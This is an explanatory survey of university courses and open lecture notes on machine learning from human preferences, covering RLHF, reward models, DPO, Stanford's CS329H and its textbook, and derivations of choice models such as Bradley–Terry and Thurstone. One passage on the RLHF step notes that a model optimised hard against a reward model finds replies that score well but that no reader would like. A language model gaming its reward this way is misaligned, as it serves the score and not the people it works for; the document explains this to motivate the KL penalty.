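# University courses and open lecture notes on machine learning from human preferences

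## What learning from human preferences means and who teaches it

Machine learning from human preferences means inferring what people want from the choices they make, and using the result to train or steer a system. Engineers apply it to recommender systems, robots and, most visibly since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, language models, which write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A few universities teach a whole course on the subject, and many more cover it in a lecture or two of a broader course. Several authors have also written guides for people who want to train models themselves.

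### From one comparison to a reward model

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow, and the model drafts two replies. One briskly tells them that they'll manage and should go over the slides and stop fretting. The other sympathises, suggests a single practice run and tells them to get some rest. A reader marks the sympathetic reply as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a similar pair to show what "style" means in a language model.

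The reader's mark is a pairwise comparison. It is evidence of a preference, meaning that this reader ranks one reply above the other. That evidence can mislead. For example, a tired reader may click the wrong button. Koyejo also warns in *Section 1*, the opening lecture of a Stanford course on the subject, that human feedback carries biases, such as favoring long replies and an authoritative tone.

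The utility of a reply is a number that stands for how much the reader values it. Nobody can observe utility directly, so researchers use a choice model, a rule that gives the probability that a person picks each option. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the difference between two replies' utilities, d, and puts it through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the utilities are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the reply with the higher utility about a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding ten to both utilities changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to Elo ratings in chess,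 where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

In practice the utilities are unknown, so engineers collect many comparisons and use the rule to find the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A fixed table of scores would be useless for a language model, which rarely writes the same reply twice. Engineers instead train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt with a reply and outputs one number. This network is usually a language model itself. The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, and Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, tells students to treat it as the equivalent of utility. A reward model can score replies nobody has judged, but those scores are guesses, and there is less reason to trust them the more a reply differs from those the readers saw.

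### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model. Lambert describes the form that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

Developers begin by making a model that follows instructions. After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, federal funds for religious charities and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops. To teach a model to answer, developers show it carefully written questions and answers and train it to predict them, just as it predicted text during pretraining.

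Next they collect comparisons between replies and fit a reward model to them.

The last step is the reinforcement learning. The language model writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to run freely, this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for the people, and an optimiser that pushes hard enough will find replies that score well and that no reader would like. Developers therefore add a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training ("policy" is the reinforcement learning word for whatever picks the next action, here the language model itself). The quantity they maximise is

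average reward − β × distance from the reference policy

where the distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probabilities over possible replies. A large β keeps the trained model close to its starting point and a small one gives it more room to chase reward. Lambert notes that a lot of research goes into how best to spend this "KL budget".

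Teachers don't all count the three steps the same way. A spring 2026 lecture at the University of Washington describes the same method but lists pretraining first and the reward model second, with no separate step for instructions.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

RLHF once meant almost everything done to a language model after pretraining. Lambert says it is now one component among several, and that the fastest-moving work is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the mathematics or code is right. Comparisons are still used where no such check exists. *Lecture 8*, from the lecture series that accompanies his *RLHF Book*, describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is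 kinder.

### Why people compare

Learning from human preferences is useful when a goal is hard to write down. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. To specify the goal directly, someone would have to define a good scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings. They could write a rough definition, but the robot would then optimise for that, often producing behaviour nobody wanted. Demonstrating the task also fails when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one.

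A person can still recognise the right behaviour on seeing it, and the 2017 experiments required only that. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equal, or that they couldn't tell. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Lambert likewise argues that, for text, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

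Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because people found comparisons easier to give "in some domains" and because they were equally useful for learning. Scoring a reply, say from 1 to 5, also relies on recognition and would seem to yield more information than a comparison. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) lists the usual worries about scores as noise, mental effort and calibration. Calibration is a problem because one person's 4 may be another person's 3. A comparison avoids this problem, since each reader only has to be consistent about the two replies on the screen.

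A comparison records which reply is better but not how much better. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, and model B polishes the wording on two others, worth 0.2 units each. Model B still wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. The logistic rule infers strength of preference from how often people choose one reply over the other, but that frequency can be the same when the stakes are very different. People will pick a reply without a typo nearly every time, and they will also pick sound medical advice over dangerous advice nearly every time.

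To address this, they asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better reply, across more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers estimated that each judgment took 6–10% longer than a comparison alone. A model trained on these amounts predicted amounts it had not seen with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on comparisons. This result is less impressive than it looks, since a model trained on amounts should be better at predicting them, but it does show that the amounts are more than noise. The time estimate is more interesting for anyone designing a study, although it rests on the impressions of only five people, whose payments were hypothetical.

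So the case for bare comparisons seems weaker than their near-universal use suggests. Some teams even collect the extra information and then discard it. Lambert, for example, describes an early Anthropic dataset in which labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, and the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model.

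### Older work on choice

Other disciplines had studied choice for decades before anyone trained a chatbot.

- Psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, supplied a model of paired comparison in 1927, when Louis Thurstone proposed a rule that, according to Stanford's *Glossary*, behaves much like Bradley–Terry in most applications.
- In economics, Daniel McFadden built the theory of choice among a fixed set of options and, as Koyejo tells students, used it to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it opened.
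- Marketing researchers used choice models to forecast demand for new products that would be expensive to make.
- Voting theorists asked how to combine many people's rankings, and found that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every single voter is consistent.

Machine learning researchers took up these ideas unevenly. In its 2024 description of Koyejo's course, Stanford calls existing approaches "largely reinvented independently in each subfield". How much of the older work students encounter depends a good deal on the kind of material they use.

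### Three kinds of teaching material

A dedicated course is a university course entirely about learning from human preferences. The clearest example is Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026). Of its eighteen sessions, one covers RLHF, one covers DPO, and the rest cover related subjects. Its open textbook is *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo.

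There are few other courses, and their titles don't reliably show what they cover. *CS 594* (2025), a mathematical course on "RLHF Theory" at the University of Illinois Chicago, has the Stanford book on its reading list. Its posted schedule starts with a month on bandit problems (choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs), turns to comparisons at the end of September for three lectures, and then moves on to general reinforcement learning. Niekum (2024) taught a course closer to the description, *CS 690*, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under the title "Human-Centric Machine Learning". After some weeks on learning from demonstrations, it had two sessions on preference learning and RLHF, one on models of human preference, and another on choosing what to ask. The Five Colleges catalogue entry for autumn 2026, *Computer Science 690S* (2026), lists Niekum as teaching "AI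 Alignment", with much the same description. The course page, UMass Amherst's *CS 690S*, now lists human feedback alongside robustness, the oversight of systems whose work people can't easily check, and the study of what goes on inside a network.

Most students will meet the subject in one or two sessions on RLHF within a broader course on reinforcement learning or language processing. Stanford also has a lecture of this kind, "Learning from Human Preferences", scheduled for 30 September 2026 in CS329X, a course on human-centred language models. The order of topics is fairly standard. *Aligning Large Language Models to Human Preference* (Verhoeven, 2025), a lecture at the University of Amsterdam, goes from fine-tuning to collecting feedback, then to the reward model, the policy and DPO. *Instructions and Alignment (II)* (O'Connor, 2025) covers RLHF and DPO in one class of an advanced language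 processing course. A reinforcement learning course at the University of Washington gave the subject more time in autumn 2025, with three sessions on RLHF, including one on personalising it.

A practitioner guide is a book, short course or tutorial written mainly for people who train models. Lambert's is the main one, with a print edition from July 2026, a web version that he keeps correcting, and accompanying code. *A Practical Guide to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kulkarni, 2026) covers similar material in 402 pages.

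These labels describe what a text is for, regardless of who employs its author. Lambert has a doctorate in robotics and wrote much of his book while working at Ai2, a non-profit research institute, a job he recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. His book counts as a practitioner guide because he wants readers to be able to "get jobs and start research projects", and he calls it "a quick book for reminders and getting started" rather than a comprehensive textbook. The Stanford authors also welcome practitioners and suggest a route through the chapters for them.

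### Three questions to put to any of them

A teacher can introduce the choice model by giving students the logistic formula as a loss function to minimise, or by deriving the formula from an assumption about how people choose. Deriving it takes longer, but students also learn when to expect the formula to fail.

Elicitation is the problem of choosing which comparisons to ask people to make. The choice matters because comparisons cost money, and a reward model learns very little from a pair of replies that everybody ranks the same way. Lambert estimates that serious data collection costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to judge the pairs on which those models disagreed most, but on some tasks this made the results worse.

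Another reader might prefer the brisk reply to the sympathetic one. A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, so it cannot represent both readers' preferences, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem by assuming that the only preference at stake is the developer's. That assumption is coherent and they state it, whereas readers of a text that never raises the issue will make some such choice without noticing.

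The Stanford book has a chapter on each question: chapter 1 on choice models, chapter 3 on elicitation, and chapter 5 on aggregation, which means combining several people's preferences into one ranking or decision. The book recommends chapters 1, 2 and 4 to practitioners, which leaves out elicitation and aggregation.

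## Stanford's course and its open textbook

In autumn 2023, CS329H was a seminar in which students did much of the teaching. By autumn 2026, it had become a lecture course with closed-book quizzes and oral exams. The textbook developed from notes for the early editions of the course, and its organization is still changing.

### 2023: students write the notes

Stanford University's posted schedule for autumn 2023 lists nineteen meetings: three ordinary lectures, seven sessions of student paper presentations, eight talks by outside speakers and a final poster session. The speakers included a psychologist, two marketing researchers, a roboticist and two specialists in mechanism design, the study of rules that give people an incentive to answer truthfully. Nathan Lambert, then at the company Hugging Face and later the author of the main practitioner guide, gave the only session on RLHF.

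Much of the reading was old. The list for the lecture on choice models included Luce's 1959 book on individual choice and Train's 1985 study of the demand for cars. The DPO paper, then a few months old, was listed as additional reading, which makes sense because DPO is built on the Bradley–Terry model. Another class covered metric elicitation, which means asking people to compare classifiers to find out how they want a classifier judged. A doctor, for example, might accept several false alarms to avoid one missed illness. Koyejo had co-written all four recommended papers for that class.

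In *Introduction*, Koyejo (2023) promised students "no homework, no exams". Grades were based on a research project (50%), presenting a class (20%), writing lecture notes (20%), and giving feedback on classmates' work (10%).

The notes went through a small version of peer review. For example, the group covering the 2 October lecture had a draft due on 16 October, received comments by 23 October and had to respond by 30 October. Each student did this for two lectures, one from the class they had presented and one by a guest. Koyejo asked for technical depth and references as well as a summary. On the book's front page, Stanford's authors credit the 2023 and 2024 notes as its first versions and thank 25 people for early contributions.

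### 2024 and 2025: lectures and homework

The 2024 edition of Stanford's course was more conventional. Staff led ten of the twenty sessions, guests led seven, and students led discussions in two. The last session was a project expo. Students had four homework assignments and a final project, and the course description no longer mentioned compiling notes.

None of the twenty titles mentions RLHF or DPO, though a guest may have covered them, since the schedule lists the guests' names without their subjects. None of the slide decks is devoted to them either. *CS329H* (Koyejo and Truong, 2024) lists seven: an introduction, two on choice models, and one each on active learning, metric elicitation, dueling bandits and preferential Bayesian optimisation. The last two are methods for finding the best option through comparisons. This is surprising two years after ChatGPT came out, in a course where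 learning from preferences is described as having advanced language modelling.

CS329H probably also ran in 2025, since Truong lists himself on Stanford University's *Services* page as a teaching fellow for the course from 2023 to 2026. No course page for 2025 seems to be public, so that year's schedule and assessment are unknown.

### The 2026 schedule

Stanford's catalogue lists Koyejo as teaching the course again in autumn 2026. The seven guest lecturers include Andreas Haupt, a co-author of the book, and Stewart Slocum, who in 2025 published an argument against relying on comparisons alone. The course has eighteen sessions in five units, with an introduction before the units and a summary after them.

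| Unit | Sessions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | Motivation |
| Foundation | 2–4 | Choice data and Bradley–Terry; random utility models and their axioms; factor models |
| Learning | 5–10 | Maximum likelihood; Bayesian estimation and fine-tuning; Fisher information and experimental design; RLHF; DPO; active elicitation for language models |
| Action | 11–13 | Assistance games; Thompson sampling; dueling bandits and preferential Bayesian optimisation |
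| Inversion | 14–15 | Style control and surrogates; bounded rationality |
| Aggregation | 16–17 | The theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite; fairness and information aggregation |
| Summary | 18 | Practical tips |

The course follows the steps of building a system. Students start with a rule for how people choose and then learn to fit it to data. They decide what to ask using Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer is expected to reveal about an unknown quantity. The Action unit covers systems that must make decisions before people's preferences are known, such as a recommender with a new user. The Inversion unit covers cases where choices are misleading, such as when readers reward a reply for its length or formatting. After that, the course turns to groups of people who disagree.

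The three schedules can be compared by counting the sessions whose titles put them under each heading.

| Sessions on | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice models | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Elicitation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RLHF | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aggregation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All meetings | 19 | 20 | 18 |

Some of these counts are debatable. The 2023 figure for choice models includes a student presentation on "interaction models", and the 2024 figure includes a student-led discussion. The zero for aggregation in 2023 is strict, since two guests spoke on mechanism design that year. One of the two aggregation lectures in 2024 was also on mechanism design, but I counted it because its title mentions aggregated preferences. If all the mechanism design sessions were counted, aggregation would have had about two sessions each time the course ran.

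Every edition has had two sessions on elicitation, but metric elicitation no longer appears in the titles, and the 2026 course instead has a session on choosing questions for language models. DPO went from an optional reading to a lecture, but RLHF and DPO together still get no more sessions than aggregation. CS329H is better for someone who wants to know what the comparisons mean and when they can't be trusted, while a student who mainly wants to train a language model would get more help from a practitioner guide.

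### Exams by pen, by voice and by machine

The 2026 project still counts for half the grade. Three written quizzes make up 30% and two oral exams 20%. Each quiz lasts fifteen minutes and has about eight multiple-choice questions and three short-answer questions. Each oral exam lasts twelve minutes, which brings the total exam time to 69 minutes. The course had no exams three years earlier.

Students also have eight weekly fifteen-minute interviews with an AI system. The interviews earn no marks, but students lose half a grade once they miss three and a full grade once they miss five. The staff say they won't use generative AI in grading, though they might use it to give feedback.

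Stanford's staff say the interviews are there "to record your learning". They require attendance from 12 October because the class is "discussion-based", and students prove they came by submitting a unique code from a ticket they get at the lecture. If two students submit the same code, neither gets credit.

The staff give no reason for the quizzes and oral exams. The most likely reason is that chatbots can now do take-home problem sets, which would also explain why the four homeworks of 2024 are gone. The staff ask students under pressure not to use chatbots as a shortcut on the project, and offer to extend deadlines instead. Students may still use any generative AI on the project if they take responsibility for the result and submit three 150-word statements, one on how they dealt with plagiarism, bias and inaccuracy, one on how they used AI and what it did for their learning, and one on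 what harm the work might do. Students who leave out any of the three lose 10% of the course grade.

The project begins with a pre-analysis plan, due on 4 November. It covers "everything except the experiments", meaning the question, at least three related papers, the methods and the intended analysis. Economists and psychologists write such plans partly to stop themselves from picking whichever analysis gives the nicest result. Stanford's stated reason is that students get feedback "before the expensive work". The plan is probably the part of the assessment most worth copying, because a badly chosen set of comparisons is hard to fix later. The finished paper and its code are due a month after the plan, and the staff check whether they can reproduce the main results from the code.

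The marking scheme gives oddly high weight to formatting, which earns 10 of the plan's 30 points, compared with 6 each for the proposed methods and the literature review. The final paper's formatting is worth another 10 points, so formatting makes up a fifth of the project grade and a tenth of the course grade, as much as a written quiz.

### What is in the book

The book has three authors. Koyejo teaches the course and Truong has been its teaching fellow since 2023. Haupt is a postdoctoral fellow in economics and computer science. According to Stanford University's *Andreas Haupt* profile, he has worked with the EU and the US Federal Trade Commission and once taught high school mathematics. The book clearly draws on economics; for example, the chapter on aggregation also covers auctions and ways of paying people for honest answers.

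As of August 2026 the book had seven chapters in three parts. The first part has one chapter, "Foundations", which covers choice models. The second has three chapters, "Learning", "Elicitation" and "Decisions", on estimating preferences, gathering them and acting on them. The third has "Aggregation", then a chapter called "Whose?" on fairness and whose preferences a system should follow, and a conclusion.

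Chapters open with a list of what students should be able to do by the end, followed by a lecture plan timed to the minute. They include worked examples and Python code throughout, along with discussion questions, short self-tests and exercises at three levels of difficulty. Stanford University's *Teaching Materials* page has slides for the introduction and the first six chapters. It also has four problem sets, but these go only as far as "Decisions", so the last two substantive chapters have exercises in the text but no separate problem set.

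The textbook's best feature is the boxes that flag assumptions and common mistakes. In Stanford University's *Action*, a box beside the theory of repeated decisions warns that all the chapter's guarantees assume fixed utilities, so they no longer apply once people's tastes drift. In *Aggregation*, a box next to a theorem linking DPO to a voting rule lists three ways the link can fail in practice. For example, labelling teams may show people too many long replies. The authors ask instructors to treat these boxes as "first-class content", arguing that knowing when a model fails matters as much as knowing when it works.

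The book doesn't always meet that standard. One worked example in Stanford University's *Whose?*, about an AI assistant for people who review scientific papers, includes the claim that a 10% sampling bias "can become a 40% performance gap after one feedback cycle". The example gives no calculation for either number, and a student could easily mistake them for a finding. The direction of the effect is plausible, since a system that serves some people badly will get less feedback from them. Its size would depend on how quickly they give up, which the example doesn't specify.

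### Routes through the chapters

Stanford's textbook has four suggested routes for different readers. All four are meant to include Chapter 1, though some readers only skim it.

- Practitioners, and those teaching applied AI, read chapters 1, 2 and 4.
- Readers who already know the economists' theory of discrete choice skim chapter 1 and study 2 and 4.
- Machine learning specialists study chapters 2 to 4.
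- Those interested in society and theory read chapters 1, 5 and 6.

Only the machine learning route includes elicitation, and it omits aggregation. A reader who takes the society route learns how to combine people's preferences but not how to choose whom to ask, although the "Whose?" chapter argues that this choice already favours some people over others. Anyone designing a real study would do better to ignore the routes and add chapter 3.

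The book's suggested calendar for a ten-week quarter also leaves too little time for "Aggregation". It allots the chapter one week, which in CS329H is two 80-minute sessions, or 160 minutes, but the chapter's own plan calls for four 50-minute lectures and a discussion section. "Decisions" gets two and a half weeks, or 400 minutes, for four 50-minute lectures and an optional fifth. An instructor who follows the calendar will therefore have to shorten the material on voting but will have time to spare for bandits.

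### The chapters move

By 6 November 2026 the book was being rearranged to match the units of the course. "Decisions" had become "Action" and moved from chapter 4 to chapter 3. "Whose?" had become "Inversion" and moved from chapter 6 to chapter 4, ahead of "Aggregation". "Elicitation" seems to have gone into chapter 2. The link for collecting informative comparisons leads to section 3.4 in the June version of "Whose?", but to section 2.19 in Stanford University's *Inversion*.

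Some of the book's cross-references still use old chapter numbers, so chapter titles are a safer guide for now. The overview of "Action", now chapter 3, still refers to chapter 3 as an earlier chapter about collecting data. "Inversion" uses numbers from an even older arrangement, in which "Foundations" was chapter 2. That arrangement goes back at least to the 2024 slides, where Koyejo points students to chapter 2 for choice models. As a result, the reference in "Inversion" to chapter 4 for elicitation now points to "Inversion" itself. The August reading routes also go wrong if applied to the November chapters, since "1, 2 and 4" would give practitioners "Inversion" where the authors meant "Decisions".

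Renaming the "Whose?" chapter also changed what readers would expect it to cover. The textbook's *Conclusion*, as it stood in May 2026, calls the chapter the book's "critical turn" from technical methods to the question of whose preferences matter. Most of the chapter is still about fairness. It treats the inversion problem, the difficulty of working back from behaviour to preferences, as one part of its discussion of elicitation. The course's Inversion unit covers style control and bounded rationality, neither of which appears in the chapter's learning outcomes or lecture plan. The course covers fairness in its Aggregation unit. For now, someone studying alone can't use the chapter as a substitute for the two Inversion lectures.

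### What outsiders can use

The book and its slides are free to read online. The recorded lectures are not public. Stanford posts the 2026 recordings on Canvas, its internal course site, and auditors need the instructor's approval to get the materials.

The book's front page gives a citation but no licence. On the teaching page, Stanford University describes the materials as adaptable to courses of other lengths. This suggests that the authors would welcome reuse, but it doesn't specify what others may copy or change, as a licence would. Instructors can link to chapters they want to assign, but should ask before publishing a modified version.

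Stanford doesn't appear to have published any evidence of how well the course or the book teaches, such as course evaluations, exam results or a comparison with students who learned the subject another way. The AI interviews could provide some, since they record what each student understands each week, but the staff haven't announced any plan to publish the results.

### Other dedicated courses

Niekum's 2024 course at UMass Amherst gave RLHF much more time than Stanford's has in any year. Four sessions had RLHF in their titles, including one on performance guarantees and one on open challenges, and two others were about modelling human choices more realistically. No session title referred to voting or aggregation. The course had no textbook, and according to UMass Amherst, Niekum's later course on AI alignment doesn't have one either. Most students wrote a critique of each reading by 8 p.m.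 the night before class, while others took on roles such as the "archaeologist", who found an older paper that had influenced the reading and a newer one that cited it. Students could use chatbots only for background research, a far stricter rule than Stanford's in 2026.

The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, from autumn 2023, leans towards robotics. Several sessions are about shared autonomy, where a person and a robot share control, as when an assistive arm helps complete a movement. Others cover interfaces that learn what a user's signals mean without a separate calibration stage, and how to choose examples that a machine will learn from quickly. The course treats comparisons as one kind of feedback, alongside demonstrations and physical corrections.

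Northwestern University's *COMP_SCI 496*, taught by Elkind, applies social choice, the theory of aggregating preferences, to RLHF. Stanford's course spends two sessions on this subject. Students at Northwestern read and present papers, mostly from 2023 onwards, and then work on research projects that extend them. The course is open to doctoral students in computer science and to others with the instructor's permission.

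## Choice models: how a comparison becomes a number

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from noise in people's judgments or from a rule about odds. Both derivations depend on an assumption that often fails for text, and pairwise comparisons do little to reveal the failure.

### Utility plus noise

In a random utility model, each option has a utility with a fixed part and a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total:

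total utility of option j = V_j + ε_j

V_j is the part a reward model estimates. The noise term ε_j stands for everything the modeller doesn't observe. For the two replies to the nervous presenter, it might include the reader's mood or a dislike of being told to stop fretting.

Noise in a choice model can mean that the same reader might choose differently on another day, or that readers have settled tastes that differ from person to person. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the second meaning. In its example, a model suggests recipes for dinner, and a recipe's appeal to each person is a base value plus an adjustment for that person. The formulas are the same under both meanings, but the difference matters when people's tastes fall into groups.

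### From Gumbel noise to the logit formula

Choice models usually draw the noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right-hand tail, which statisticians also use for extremes such as the worst flood of the year. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Koyejo's slides give the resulting choice formula without a proof, but the proof is short. It uses the weight of option j, defined as w_j = e^(V_j).

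1. Suppose option 1's total utility comes out at t. A rival j stays below t if its noise is less than t − V_j, which has probability exp(−w_j e^(−t)).
2. The noise terms are independent, so the probability that every rival stays below t is the product of these.
3. The probability density of option 1's total at t is w_1 e^(−t) exp(−w_1 e^(−t)). Multiplying this by the product from step 2 gives w_1 e^(−t) exp(−W e^(−t)), where W is the sum of all the weights, including w_1.
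4. Integrating over every possible t gives the probability that option 1 wins. With z = e^(−t), the integral becomes that of w_1 e^(−Wz) from zero to infinity, which is w_1 / W.

So the probability of picking option 1 from n options is

e^(V_1) / (e^(V_1) + … + e^(V_n))

Economists call this formula the logit model, and machine learning researchers call it softmax. If three replies have utilities 1, 0 and 0, readers pick them 58%, 21% and 21% of the time. With only two options, dividing top and bottom by e^(V_1) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_1 − V_2))), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

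The logit formula also covers rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person picks a favourite from the full list, then a favourite from what remains, and so on, and the formula gives the probability of each pick.

This proof doesn't explain why human judgment should have Gumbel noise. Gumbel noise is appealing mainly because it gives the integral a simple solution. The assumption to check is in step 2, which treats a reader's unexplained liking for one reply as independent of their unexplained liking for another.

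### Thurstone's bell curve

Thurstone's 1927 model uses Gaussian noise, the ordinary bell curve. If each option's noise has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent noise terms has standard deviation √2 σ, and the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

Φ((V_1 − V_2) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below x. If σ is set to make the two curves equally steep at zero, they are hard to tell apart over most of their range.

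| Difference in utility | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The two models differ in the tails. When two replies are 5 apart in utility, Bradley–Terry gives the worse one about a 1 in 150 chance of being chosen, and Thurstone about 1 in 1,150. The fitted utilities will therefore move further to accommodate a stray click on such a pair under Thurstone's Gaussian model.

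With three or more options, Gaussian noise no longer gives a simple formula, so software has to approximate the probabilities. But the modeller can correlate Gaussian noise between options. Koyejo gives this as the remedy when options share unobserved qualities, and it would help greatly with near-identical replies.

### Luce's route

In his 1959 book, the psychologist Duncan Luce started from choice probabilities. His independence condition is that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. If diners choose soup over salad two to one, they should still do so after the kitchen adds a pie, even though the pie takes customers from both.

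The logit formula follows, provided every option has some chance of being picked. Any option can serve as a yardstick with a weight of 1. Every other option j has a weight w_j equal to its odds against the yardstick when only those two are on offer. If options j and k are on a menu with the yardstick, the condition implies that their odds against it are still w_j to 1 and w_k to 1, so the odds of j against k are w_j to w_k. By the same condition, those odds hold on every menu that includes both. The probabilities on any menu are therefore proportional to the weights, and because they add up to 1, each option's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. Setting V_j to the logarithm of w_j gives the logit formula.

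The two derivations lead to the same model. *Discovering context effects from raw choice data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) points out that it is the only random utility model that satisfies Luce's condition. A fully general model of ten replies would need a probability for each of their 3,628,800 possible rankings, but under Luce's condition ten utilities are enough.

The condition can also be tested with pairs. If readers choose A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, they should choose A over C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, no set of utilities will fit all three results.

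Stanford's glossary uses the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for both Luce's condition and Arrow's condition on how a group ranks its options. It defines only Luce's, so a student who looks up the phrase after reading the entry on Arrow's theorem will find the wrong definition.

### Who devised the model

Bradley–Terry is described in the conclusion to the Stanford book as "introduced in 1952 for ranking chess players". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry did publish the model in 1952, but their paper was on "incomplete block designs", a topic in the statistics of experiments. The chess application came from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published the model in 1928. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes Bradley and Terry's work as an independent rediscovery.

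Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others. Glickman observes in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo asserted the formula without deriving it from noise or a condition on odds. Zermelo tried it on the New York tournament of 1924, and Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician who had won that tournament, wrote to him in appreciation. The statisticians who revived the method in the 1950s didn't cite Zermelo, and Glickman suspects they may not have known of his paper. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, two of them, Bradley and Terry, pointed out something Zermelo had missed, that taking logarithms puts the strengths on a linear scale.

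On the history slide in both the 2023 and 2024 course decks, Koyejo also mistakenly credits Luce in 1959 with "Conditional logit analysis of qualitative choice behavior", the title of a later paper by McFadden. The reference list at the end of each deck correctly gives Luce's book, *Individual Choice Behavior*. Anyone searching for the title on the slide would find McFadden's work on random utility and could easily miss that Luce's approach was different.

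### Adding the person: Rasch and factor models

Luce's formula has no term for the person choosing. Andrich (2002), in *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, considers this a flaw because preferences depend on the person.

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, does include the person. The probability that person i answers question j correctly is the logistic function of U_i − V_j, the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Stanford University's *Rasch models* notes, which use basketball as their example, explain the link to Bradley–Terry. A team can appear on either side of a Bradley–Terry match-up, whereas in Rasch people are always on one side and questions on the other.

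The Rasch model also suits accept-or-reject data, such as whether a viewer agrees to watch a suggested film. V_j is then the film's threshold, and U_i is the viewer's general willingness to watch things. The model still can't represent differences in taste, because more willing viewers accept more films but all viewers rank them in the same order, from lowest threshold to highest.

Factor models, the subject of the fourth lecture in Stanford's 2026 schedule, do allow for differences in taste. Each option has a list of quality scores, each person has a list of weights, and the person's utility for an option is the sum of each score times its weight. Suppose the sympathetic reply scores 1 for warmth and 0 for brevity, and the brisk reply scores 0 and 1. A reader who puts a weight of 2 on warmth and 1 on brevity has utilities of 2 and 1, and chooses the sympathetic reply 73% of the time. For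 a reader with weights of 0 and 2, the utilities are 0 and 2, and the figure drops to 12%. The fitting procedure estimates both lists from the choices, so nobody has to name the qualities in advance. But the data must show which answers came from the same person, so a dataset without annotator identities can't be used to fit the model.

In a factor model, someone who likes warmth always wants more of it. Koyejo also teaches the ideal-point model, in which each person has a preferred point in the space of qualities and picks the option nearest to it, so a reply can be too warm for them. This model can sometimes learn from fewer answers, but the modeller has to choose how to measure distance.

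### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard test of Luce's condition is about commuting. Suppose half of a city's commuters always drive and the other half take a bus of any colour. When the choice is between a car and a red bus, the odds are 1:1. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus, and bus riders split evenly between the two. The car now has a 50% share and each bus has 25%, so the odds of car to red bus have risen to 2:1.

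A logit model fitted to the original choices gives the car and the red bus equal weights, and it has to give the blue bus the same weight as the red one. It therefore predicts one third each, which means that one commuter in six would give up driving after the addition of a bus that differs only in colour.

Suppose that no commuter makes the same choice every time. Drivers give the car a weight of 99 and each bus a weight of 1, while bus riders give the car a weight of 1 and each bus a weight of 99. Every commuter then follows Luce's formula exactly, but the odds of car to red bus across all commuters are 1:1 before the blue bus arrives and about 1.94:1 afterwards. The population breaks the condition that each group obeys because the car's average share comes mostly from drivers and the red bus's comes mostly from bus riders.

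Economists call such a mixture of groups a mixed logit. In *Axiomatization of the Mixed Logit Model*, each logit in the mixture describes one subpopulation. Xu and colleagues call the same construction a "soft choice model" and state in passing that it satisfies Luce's condition. That is true if everyone has the same utilities, but not in general, as the commuter example shows.

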